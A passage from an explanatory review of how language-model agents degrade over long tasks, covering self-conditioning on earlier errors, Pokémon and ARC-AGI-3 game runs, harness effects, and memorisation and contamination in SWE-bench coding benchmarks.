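Even with an error-free record, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, and each increase in the share of wrong answers lowered accuracy further. Size helped only with the first problem. Very large models without thinking, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free record, but still got worse when the record contained errors.

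Sinha and colleagues suspect that self-conditioning comes from the same pattern-continuing ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. Chess-GPT's weak play after random moves may have a similar cause.

A record full of wrong sums may be unfamiliar, but looking up a word and adding a number stay as familiar as they were on the first turn.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that earlier errors and length both affect accuracy in long written answers. Models were more accurate near the beginning than later on. Changing the share of earlier text that was correct changed later accuracy, but longer answers still did worse when that share was held fixed. Errors spread throughout the earlier text had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten statements, which suggests that models respond to all of the earlier text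 and not just to the most recent errors.

### When late steps are harder without looking it

Even a repetitive task can become harder in subtle ways. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time with thinking switched off. For each record, the model had to update a running count, add two numbers and report whether the record's code had appeared before.

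In 20 runs, the count was never wrong, and the model's accuracy at adding did not clearly change. But its chance of a first error in spotting repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

The late repeats were harder, so that decline does not show that the model got worse as the run went on. A code can return after 150 or 300 steps only late in a run, and the model missed 20 of the 80 that returned after 150. When codes returned after 5 or 40 steps, it missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so there was no decline at these shorter distances. The model also reported new codes as repeats once in the first half and 39 times in the second, when there were many more old codes to confuse them with.

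Serval also changed the model's count to a number ten too high. In all 20 runs the model carried on counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count came before each message, the model returned to the right number within two steps.

This differs from self-conditioning as Sinha and colleagues measure it. A single early mistake can make every later answer wrong without the model getting worse at each step. Each later count is still one more than the last, so all of them would be correct under step accuracy.

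### What thinking repairs

Sinha and colleagues repeated the edited-record experiment with Qwen3 models in thinking mode, and self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The researchers offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards correct results, which may weaken a model's habit of continuing whatever the text suggests. The record also leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works through each new turn separately. When the researchers read the reasoning, they found the models didn't refer to their previous answers.

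Other remedies worked less well or had a narrower use:

- Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step made them more accurate, but they still got worse as the share of errors in the record rose.
- Asking models to check their previous total helped the Gemma3 models early on. The checks used up the available context, though, and performance then fell more sharply.
- Keeping only the most recent turns in the record helped considerably. It works here because the next answer depends only on the last total and the new word. It also shortens the record, so the improvement can't all be credited to removing errors.
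- Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.

The last result probably differs from the million-move Hanoi run because voting removes random slips but not errors that a shared record makes more likely in every answer. In the Hanoi run, Meyerson and colleagues voted on answers that each began from a clean position.

Thinking doesn't protect models from every kind of error in the context. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, showed reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check these before solving it themselves. On ten fairly hard problems from the 2024 AIME contest, with 16 attempts at each, accuracy changed as follows:

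| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |

The strongest models lost little accuracy, while the smaller ones lost much more. Explicitly telling the models that the solution they had read was wrong didn't restore their accuracy. In an arithmetic game where the researchers could compare the structure of two solutions, the models' new attempts resembled the wrong ones they had just read.

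Both studies used Qwen3-32B, so the difference probably lies in the task. In the running sum, a thinking model can ignore its earlier answers, but Cheng and colleagues told the model to examine a wrong solution to the problem it was solving. Many programming agents have to do the same, reading their own failed attempts in order to fix them.

### How far models could count in 2025, and later results

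Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with the right total at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. With thinking, the 2025 results were 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,750 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's to about one in 1,900.

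In principle, a network could add a list of numbers all at once instead of one after another. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with multiplication of small matrices, which is harder to do in parallel. Again, models managed almost nothing without reasoning and much more with it.

Those figures are now out of date, and later work uses harder tasks. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model compute MD5, a standard function that turns a file into a short code, through 196 calls to simple tools. Each call depends on earlier results, and one wrong bit can make the final code wrong. The model became reliable when it repeated individual operations and kept the most common answer for each. The researchers present this as evidence against the view that compounding errors and self-conditioning prevent models from completing long exact tasks.

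Newer models still decline on some longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asks models to write code for working 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. In one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-stage tasks was about a fifth of its score on short ones. Claude Fable 5.1's score fell by a similar amount when it used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it used OpenAI's own tool, Codex CLI.

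The decline therefore depends on both the model and the software around it. Scenes with more stages may also be harder to build for other reasons, and nobody has measured how familiar they are, so we can't tell from these scores what causes the decline.

### Repeated mistakes in ordinary agent tasks

To see whether self-conditioning matters outside arithmetic, Sinha and colleagues read failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for cases in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. They roughly estimate that this happened in 20% of the failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 48% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

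These are shares of failed runs, not of all runs, and the researchers acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. It may have been copying its own earlier behaviour, or it may never have learned to handle that kind of product search, in which case it would have been stuck even if its earlier failed steps had been removed from the record.

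Restarting the agent from the same page with its earlier searches deleted would help show why it got stuck, which reading the run can't settle. If the agent then found the product, the record of those searches probably caused the failure. If it got stuck again, the situation itself was too hard or too unfamiliar. Without such a test, a late decline is not evidence that novelty caused it, because accuracy also fell in the running sum, where every turn required the same lookup and addition.

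## Video games: Pokémon and the unseen games of ARC-AGI-3

In the 1990s role-playing games Pokémon Red and Blue, the player walks between towns, trains captured creatures to fight, wins eight badges from gym leaders and finally beats a group of champions. FireRed is a later remake. Fans have published walkthroughs of all three, so language models have probably been trained on the solution many times. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from 2026 whose designers tried to make them unlike any existing game. If language models fail because a game is unfamiliar, they should do much better at Pokémon than at ARC-AGI-3.

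### Where the models got stuck in Kanto

To play, a language model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the game, presses the buttons it chooses and manages its context. The harnesses have differed as much as the models:

| Model | Game | Help from the harness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Red | Text from the game's memory, a navigation tool | Near the third gym after about 35,000 actions |
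| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Blue | A minimap, helpers for pathfinding and boulder puzzles | Finished in May; a second run took 406.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | Markings for walkable squares, stored notes | Stuck in Victory Road, the last cave |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Red | Much the same | Victory Road after 30,000 steps, then stuck for months |
| Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026 | Red | Also a zoom tool and saved screenshots | Finished |
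| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | FireRed | Screenshots only | Finished |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | FireRed | Screenshots only | Finished |

The blog post *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* follows the Claude runs on Pokémon Red. It also reports that a Gemini model finished Pokémon Blue in early 2026 without the minimap and the helpers, although it could still write its own pathfinding programs. The time for Gemini 2.5 Pro's second run comes from *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026), which tests how fast AI agents can finish games. Step counts are hard to compare even between Claude models, because Opus 4.7 could press more buttons per step than its predecessors.

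Claude's progress was uneven. Opus 4.5 needed 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co., a multi-story office building, and over 50,000 more to get through it. The Safari Zone, which viewers had dreaded, took only 8,000 steps, but Cinnabar Mansion then took 112,000. If the growing length of the run had caused the slow progress, the Safari Zone should have been slow as well.

Walkthroughs cover the late game as thoroughly as the early game, and later Claude models recalled the order of the plot and the rough location of important items. But they apparently knew little about how to solve individual puzzles. In the Silph Co. building, the player needs a key that lies on the floor. Opus 4.5 treated items on the floor as worthless and often mistook the key for an irrelevant character, even though the harness labelled such objects. It also lost track of which floors of the building it had searched. In the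 mansion, it couldn't work out which switches moved which barriers, and it copied its mistakes into its notes.

Victory Road requires the player to push boulders onto switches. According to the post, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 couldn't see the switches, but a viewer replied that Opus 4.6 noticed them but usually dismissed them as items or decoration. Opus 4.6 once recorded what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, and then deleted the note while tidying its files. Opus 4.7 recognised the switches without using the new zoom tool, but still took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing one boulder to the left.

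These stalls point to problems with seeing, remembering and spatial reasoning. Knowledge of the game probably helped the models get from one obstacle to the next. According to the post, an early Gemini run overtook Claude because Gemini remembered that a tree the player can cut down blocks the way out of one city. Gemini's harness also gave it more help, so this knowledge may not have been the whole reason.

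### Repeating what is already in the record

Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) gives some evidence on the separate roles of vision and memory. The harness gave the model data from the game's RAM as well as images. When the developer removed all images during one part of the game, the model played about as well as before, so difficulty interpreting images wasn't what limited it there.

Google also reports that once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, though it calls this observation anecdotal. The repetition resembles self-conditioning, although the repeated actions need not have been mistakes. The repetition could also have caused the long context, because an agent that is stuck for some other reason will repeat itself and fill its context.

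Fujinuma and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. In one of their settings, an agent edits a complete list of button presses for a game level, replays it, sees the result and tries again, for 200 rounds. All seven agents that began with a slow but successful recording ended with a time within 12% of the recording's. When six of the models started without a recording, five finished the level 3.8 to 4.9 times faster than they had with it. The recording seems to have kept the agents close to a poor route, even though it contained no failure.

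Incorrect notes can make a model play worse. Hu's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes a small model that wrongly recorded early on that it could not move in any direction. It relied on this note over what the screen showed for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu abandoned the run. Hu then added an instruction to treat notes as guesses.

### A Pokémon game without a walkthrough

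Anthropic announced that Fable 5 had beaten FireRed using only screenshots, but it published no step count, cost or number of attempts. Hu built a similar harness to check the claim. On each turn, the model receives one screenshot and its own notes, and every 20 turns it replaces its history with a summary. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns.

The notes showed how much the model already knew about the game. At turn 78, it wrote that it would have to collect an item called Oak's Parcel and take it to a professor, although the game didn't mention the item until turn 219. The prompt included an instruction not to rely on memory of Pokémon games.

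Hu then tried a game that the model is unlikely to have read about. Pokémon Team Rocket Edition is a fan-made version released in January 2026, with a new story and new places to explore. In Hu, in *The Brave Wanderer*, the results of 2,000 turns on each game are as follows:

| Measure | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
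| Tokens written | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated dialogues | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated screens | 8% | 11% |
| Updates to notes | 68 | 66 |

Fable 5 got about a third as far in the unfamiliar game while writing nearly twice as much. It learned the menus, caught creatures and won a rematch against an opponent who had beaten it, but it mainly struggled to find its way. At turn 456, it walked past a building with the emblem of a Pokémon Center, where players heal their creatures. At turn 1,570, a character sent it to that building, but Fable 5 went back to its starting base. Near the end of the run, it was still guessing in its notes where the building might be.

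Here, unfamiliarity slowed the model from the start of the game, well before the episode became long. But Hu ran each game only once and acknowledges that the new game's first maze is much harder than FireRed's first town. Some of the gap may also be ordinary variation. Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* reports that the same model won its first badge in Sapphire, another well-known game, after about 1,110 turns, nearly 700 fewer than in FireRed. Hu attributes the improvement mainly to giving the model more freedom in taking notes and pressing buttons.

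Fable 5 also did badly in an official game, Pokémon Crystal, where it spent 763 turns, including restarts, without getting past one early route. It correctly understood that the player can jump down ledges but not climb them. Hu thinks the model remembers Crystal's plot only in outline, whereas it remembers FireRed's almost line by line. That is plausible, but a model can know a game's plot without knowing its map. According to Hu's *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone*, the Chinese model Kimi K3 knew FireRed's story but explored the same ground repeatedly when run on Hu's harness.

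Hu plans a better test next, using FireRed with its map rearranged. The graphics and rules would stay the same, but the model's memory of the original map would mislead it instead of helping.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation tests whether AI systems can learn new skills as efficiently as people. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, of which 25 are public. The games contain no words, numbers, familiar stories or recognisable pictures of things such as keys or flowers. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and nothing on the screen explains the controls or the goal.

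The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned with new mechanics, so late levels are by design both harder and less familiar. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total (*Schema*, 2026).

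Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed on their first attempt. The median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes.

The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number a person needs. If h is the human count for a level (roughly the median among the players who completed it) and a is the model's count, the level score is

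S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore scores 1% for that level. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that doesn't complete the later levels can't make up for them with efficient play on the early ones.

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40% and GPT-5.4 0.20%. A model can score this low and still solve some levels. The first level of a five-level game is worth a fifteenth of the total. A model that beat every first level but no others, using five times as many actions as a person, would score less than 0.3%. The same play would look much better if only first levels counted.

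### A first level won by accident

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning. Both models scored below 0.5%, and the recordings show why success on the first level often did not lead to success on later levels.

In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while acting on a false theory that a click teleported the active character. The level was forgiving enough that the error didn't stop it. The second level required the player to match shapes and push objects, but Opus kept acting on the same theory and never recovered. In another game, it correctly identified mirrored movement on the first level and a new movable axis on the second, but then invented further rules about punching holes.

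The failure in the first game looks like the result of an early mistake that did no harm until later, and the failure in the second looks more like trouble with a new rule. Starting the models on level 2 without their earlier notes would help separate these causes, though they would also lose whatever they had correctly learned on level 1.

The models repeatedly interpreted what they saw as Tetris, Frogger, Breakout or some other known game because a few cells looked similar, then wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply. This error differs from the one in random chess positions, where models broke rules that they had certainly read.

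### From below 1% to 99.9%

Scores rose slowly at first, then quickly. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% at the start of June 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had scored 30.2% and completed five public games that no model had beaten before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributes this to stronger logical reasoning, and that Anthropic's Fable models scored around 20%.

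Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could finish FireRed, which takes a person about 25 hours, but failed most of a set of games that take people minutes. Unfamiliar rules are one obvious explanation, but the harness could also be responsible, and OpenAI tested that possibility.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old messages instead of deleting them.

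| Model and games | Official harness | Reasoning kept, history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of one public game in which no leading model had got past the first. The rules were just as unfamiliar as before, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain why it had stalled. Cutting old turns helped with the running sums in the previous section because only the last total mattered, but in these games it removes what the model has learned about the rules.

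Memory doesn't explain the whole rise. Even with the official harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra recorded each game's objects, coordinates, rules and planned moves in a compact notation of its own. Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the official harness, but when its reasoning was kept, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, including none.

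OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the 99.9% figure in September 2026. In a separate test, ARC Prize gave the model a sandbox, where it wrote its own maze solvers and planners.

A score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for a decline across levels. If Astra had failed only the last level of one seven-level game, it would have lost a quarter of that game's points, or about 0.45 percentage points over the 55 games. At maximum effort, it scored 98.6% and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

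Other models may also have been more capable than their official scores suggest. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents reports that Opus 5 completed every level with its own agent harness. Presumably these were the public games, which ARC Prize doesn't accept as a measure of general ability because developers can study them. That caution is justified, since with a harness that researchers had developed on three public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one variant of another game but stayed at 0% on a different one.

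Training on similar games is harder to rule out. At the launch, the foundation warned that developers could generate huge numbers of lookalike games and train on them. It believes something like this had already happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. As evidence, it points out that Gemini 3 used the right colour code for those puzzles although the prompt hadn't supplied it. The private games protect against memorised solutions, but less well against practice on thousands of games of the same type. OpenAI states that its two harness settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement doesn't cover the training data.

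The result is more impressive if Astra hadn't practised on similar games, but even if it had, the result shows that it can learn new rules within a familiar format. Either way, unfamiliar rules no longer stop the best model in short games of this kind, though six months earlier they had stopped its predecessors within a level or two.

### Eight minutes and twenty-five hours

A person takes about 185 times as long to finish FireRed as to complete a typical successful attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game. ARC Prize notes that its games are tightly limited, that the same action always has the same effect in a given situation, and that each game has a fixed goal. A player who works out the rules can soon finish. In a role-playing game, the player also has to remember a town seen hours earlier, which Fable 5 failed to do in Team Rocket Edition. None of the results here comes from a game that both has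 new rules and is as long as FireRed.

OpenAI cites a closer test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel to a well-known one, and a single challenge is much shorter than a Pokémon playthrough.

*SpeedrunBench* pairs popular games with open-source ones that are less likely to appear in training data. The agents came closest to a human record in SuperTux, a little-known game similar to Super Mario Bros., where the route they built from scratch took 18% longer than the record. This counts against any simple rule that agents do better at familiar games, though fewer people have competed to set records in SuperTux, and the agents had 200 rounds to improve their route through one short level.

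Fujinuma and colleagues had models play Pokémon Blue live. Opus 5 needed about four times as many frames as the human record to reach the first badge, and Grok 4.6 needed nearly twelve times as many. The researchers pair Pokémon with Tuxemon, a similar but obscure role-playing game. Playing both games to the end with the same harness would test the effect of unfamiliarity over a long episode much more directly than comparing FireRed with a set of eight-minute puzzles.

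## Coding agents in repositories they remember

Fable 5 probably got further in FireRed than in the unfamiliar Pokémon game partly because it had read so much about FireRed. Coding agents can have a similar advantage, because their best-known tests use bugs from popular open-source projects, whose code, bug reports and fixes were online for years before the models were trained.

### From bug report to fix

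An agent starts with a bug report (an issue) and a copy of the project's files (a repository). It reads the issue and searches the repository for the code responsible. It has to search because these repositories can exceed 100,000 lines and don't fit in a model's context, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The agent then often writes a short script that reproduces the fault, changes the code, and runs the script and the project's tests to check the result.

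In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, Django overwrites a programmer's method with its own version. The agent has to find the line that does this and make it run only if the programmer hasn't already defined the method.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, contains 2,294 such tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task has two sets of tests, which the agent never sees. One set fails on the original code and should pass after the bug is fixed. The other should pass both before and after. An agent solves a task only if its change passes every test, so an agent that finds the right file but writes a faulty fix scores the same as one that never finds the file.

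In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard version. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that nearly half of these tasks come from Django. The reviewers expected about 90% of the 500 tasks to take an experienced engineer less than an hour. The human fixes change an average of 13.3 lines in 1.2 files, according to *SWE-Touch* (2026).

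### Naming the file without seeing the project

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) asked ten models for the path of one file that needed changing to fix each issue. The models were given only the project's name and the text of the issue, not the repository. An answer was correct if it exactly matched any file in the human fix.

| Source of the issues | Average of ten models | Range | Average where the issue gives no path |
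|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 60–76% | 59% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 64% | 57–71% | 57% |
| Newer issues, same 12 projects | 50% | 43–59% | 39% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 50% | 46–56% | 37% |
| Eleven C# projects | 25% | 20–36% | 12% |

OpenAI's o3 scored highest on SWE-bench Verified, at 76%. The seven other projects include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which are also likely to be in the training data. The abstract gives 53% as the best result on the seven projects, but the chart shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus.

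The right-hand column excludes issues that mention the file or include an import statement that reveals it, and the gap between Verified and the other projects remains. The gap is also unlikely to come from the 12 projects having a clearer structure, with file names that are easy to guess, because newer issues from the same projects have much the same structure and accuracy on them was no higher than on the seven other projects. Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised particular tasks and are also biased towards the 12 projects, but their results support the first claim much better than the second.

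The engineers chose Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, but this can't explain much of the gap, since accuracy on the rest of SWE-bench was only slightly lower. The newer issues may be harder to locate in the code if projects fix their simplest bugs first. They may also come from a different mix of the 12 projects.

A second experiment helps separate guessing from remembering. In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) gave two Claude models the issue text, either alone or with a list of every file path in the repository. From the text alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet named at least one correct file for 71% of Verified tasks, but for only 39% of 109 tasks from January 2025, after its training data ended. With the list, it named at least one correct file for 82% of the tasks in each set.

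The January issues therefore described their bugs clearly enough for the model to pick out a likely file, but the model did not know the paths. On two other sets of tasks, the list narrowed the gap but did not close it. Prathifkumar and colleagues also report a large gap in how often the models named every file in the fix, even with the list, but this comparison favours Verified because most of its fixes involve a single file.

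An agent has to find the file early in an episode, so remembering paths can make it look more capable at the start than it is later. The experiment with the list suggests this advantage is limited, since a real agent can list the files with its first command.

### Reproducing the code

Liang and colleagues also tested whether models remembered the fixes themselves. They showed eight models the code just before each passage that the human fix had changed, but not the issue, and asked them to continue the code. The models reproduced at least one changed passage word for word in between 11.7% (o3-mini) and 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus) of Verified tasks. Some of these passages are probably short enough for a model to predict without having memorized them. The researchers ran this test only on Verified, so there is no baseline for how often that happens.

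Their other test of memorised code has a baseline. They deleted the functions that the human fix had changed and asked the models to write them again, using the issue, the function names and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in each answer also appeared in the fixed code. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the seven other projects. On the newer issues, six of the eight models wrote code closer to the buggy version than to the fixed one, as one would expect if their training data had included the old code but not the fix.

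Claude 4 Opus named the right file for 73% of Verified tasks but reproduced part of the fix exactly for only 31.6%. This suggests memory helps more with finding the bug than with fixing it. The comparison is rough because some of the file names were guesses and a model can benefit from remembering how a fix worked without recalling the exact code.

### The same bugs under other names

None of these tests involved a complete episode. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, ran agents on both original and disguised versions of Verified tasks. To disguise a task, they consistently renamed the project's files, classes and functions, so that Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. They also reworded the issue, reordered parts of the relevant files and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. Software translated the agent's commands back into the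 original names so that the usual tests could score the result.

| Model | Solved, original | Solved, disguised | Average actions, original | Average actions, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11 | 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51 | 92 |

The Gemini model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered the success rate by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered it by at most 2 points.

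In the Django task about the overwritten method, the agent took 37 actions in the original repository. It searched for the method's name, opened the right file and soon saw the problem. In the disguised repository, it read through files, tests and configuration to work out what the new names referred to, and took 217 actions to reach the same fix. For the two models whose actions the researchers broke down, more than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the repository. That share is less significant if exploration also takes up most of an ordinary run.

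The new names might make the code harder for anyone to understand, since "LedgerSuite" is a poor description of a set of database queries. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them either way. This is limited evidence, because a drop in the same proportion as on Verified would have meant only four or five fewer solved tasks, which chance could hide. The number of actions is more informative. It rose by 8% on the new tasks, compared with 76% on Verified, so the disguise added much less work where the model had less to remember.

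Familiarity helps even when an agent can search the repository, though much of the benefit is saved effort. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most actions in disguised repositories and lost the fewest points.

### Contamination and new tasks in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the human fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Gemini produced both for one Django task when given only the task's ID.

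One of OpenAI's examples shows that memory can help with the edit too. The hidden tests for another Django task require a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. An engineer working only from the issue would have had little reason to choose that name.

OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. They found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%), mostly tests that demanded details the issue didn't specify. OpenAI describes these tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Yet by September, Claude Opus 5 had solved 97.0% of Verified, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). That leaves 15 failures, so Opus 5 must have solved at least 67 of the flawed tasks. Knowing a project's conventions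 may have helped it guess some of the missing details, but it may well have remembered others.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified after finding much less contamination in Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. Lower scores on Pro don't show how much memory helped on Verified, because Pro's tasks are also larger. The human fixes that *SWE-Touch* measured in Pro average 361 lines.

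SWE-rebench (2026), which supplied the newer tasks for Prathifkumar and Chen, limits contamination by continually collecting new issues and marking results on tasks older than the model. In its spring 2026 ranking, which uses 57 tasks from 46 repositories, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3% and GPT-5.2 second with 64.4%. The best score on Verified at about that time was 80.9%. Memory may explain part of the difference, but the new tasks may also be harder, and with only 57 tasks the margin of error is about plus or minus 12 points. The ranking predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

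Opus 4.6 attempted each new task five times. It solved 34 tasks every time, never solved 17, and had mixed results on only six. If every attempt had the same 65.3% chance of success regardless of the task, it would have solved only about seven tasks all five times. Most of its failures therefore depended on the task rather than on slips that could happen in any run.

### Where failed runs go wrong

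Several studies measure the stages of an episode separately. *SWE-Ladder* (2026) does so on all 500 Verified tasks. It records what share of the right files the agent changed and whether the agent reproduced the fault, reran its script without a failure after the last edit, and solved the task. A successful rerun shows only that the agent checked its work, since the agent's script can pass while the hidden tests fail.

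*Coherence Collapse* (2026) compares 16,758 runs with the human fixes at three stages: searching for files, reading functions and editing them. It concludes that capable models are limited more by the quality of their fixes than by their ability to find the code. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) identifies the first stage that went wrong in each failed SWE-bench run. More than half of the failed runs of Nemotron-3 30B, a small model, first went wrong when it didn't find the right file. The much larger Nemotron-3 550B and Mistral Medium 3.5 reached the right lines in most of their failed runs but wrote a faulty fix.

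The larger models' results look like a decline from early steps to late ones, but they don't show that the late steps were less familiar. Writing a fix may be harder than finding where it belongs. A 13-line change also leaves nearly all the original code in place, unlike tasks where an agent builds on its own earlier code. Memory may also have made the early steps easier, since both studies used tasks from well-known repositories. Applying the same measures to Chen and colleagues' disguised repositories would show how much of the difference between finding and fixing remains.

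Agents can also find the right files in projects outside the 12. *SWE-Explore* (2026) tests only the search stage, using 848 tasks from 203 projects in ten programming languages. The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* reports that general-purpose agents usually found the right file but identified only 14 to 19% of the lines that mattered. The researchers chose those lines mainly from what successful agents had read before fixing the bug, so not every line was necessary.

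The models then received different shares of this code and had to write the fix. On the easier tasks, they mostly failed when they saw less than half of it, and their success rate rose sharply between 50% and 75%. Extra irrelevant code did little harm. Some faulty fixes may therefore result from the agent reading too little of the right file before it starts editing.

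## Coding agents that extend their own programs

The agents in the previous section mostly made small changes to programs that people had written. By contrast, an agent that keeps adding features to a program it wrote inherits every bug and awkward design it has already produced. Pomerleau's driving network had a similar problem, because its own steering determined what it would see next.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when agents repeatedly extend their own programs. It has 36 hand-written programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets an empty folder and a description of a program to write. At each later checkpoint, it gets the folder from the previous one and a description of new features to add. Each checkpoint starts a new conversation, so the agent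 knows its earlier decisions only from the code.

The descriptions cover only what a user could observe, such as the commands a program accepts and the output it prints. The agent decides how to organise the code. It never sees the tests or their results, so it can't use them to find out that it failed an earlier checkpoint.

### A search tool that outgrows its design

In a problem called code_search, the agent builds a tool for searching source code:

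1. Find exact text, or text that fits a pattern of characters, in Python files.
2. Do the same for JavaScript and C++.
3. Find code by its structure, using placeholders that stand for any single piece of code.
4. Add rules that select parts of that structure, and fix matches automatically.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

The simplest program for the first checkpoint reads each Python file as plain text and notes where the pattern occurs. If the agent hard-coded Python into the search function, it has to rewrite or copy that function at the second checkpoint. If it kept a separate list of languages and file extensions, it only has to add to the list.

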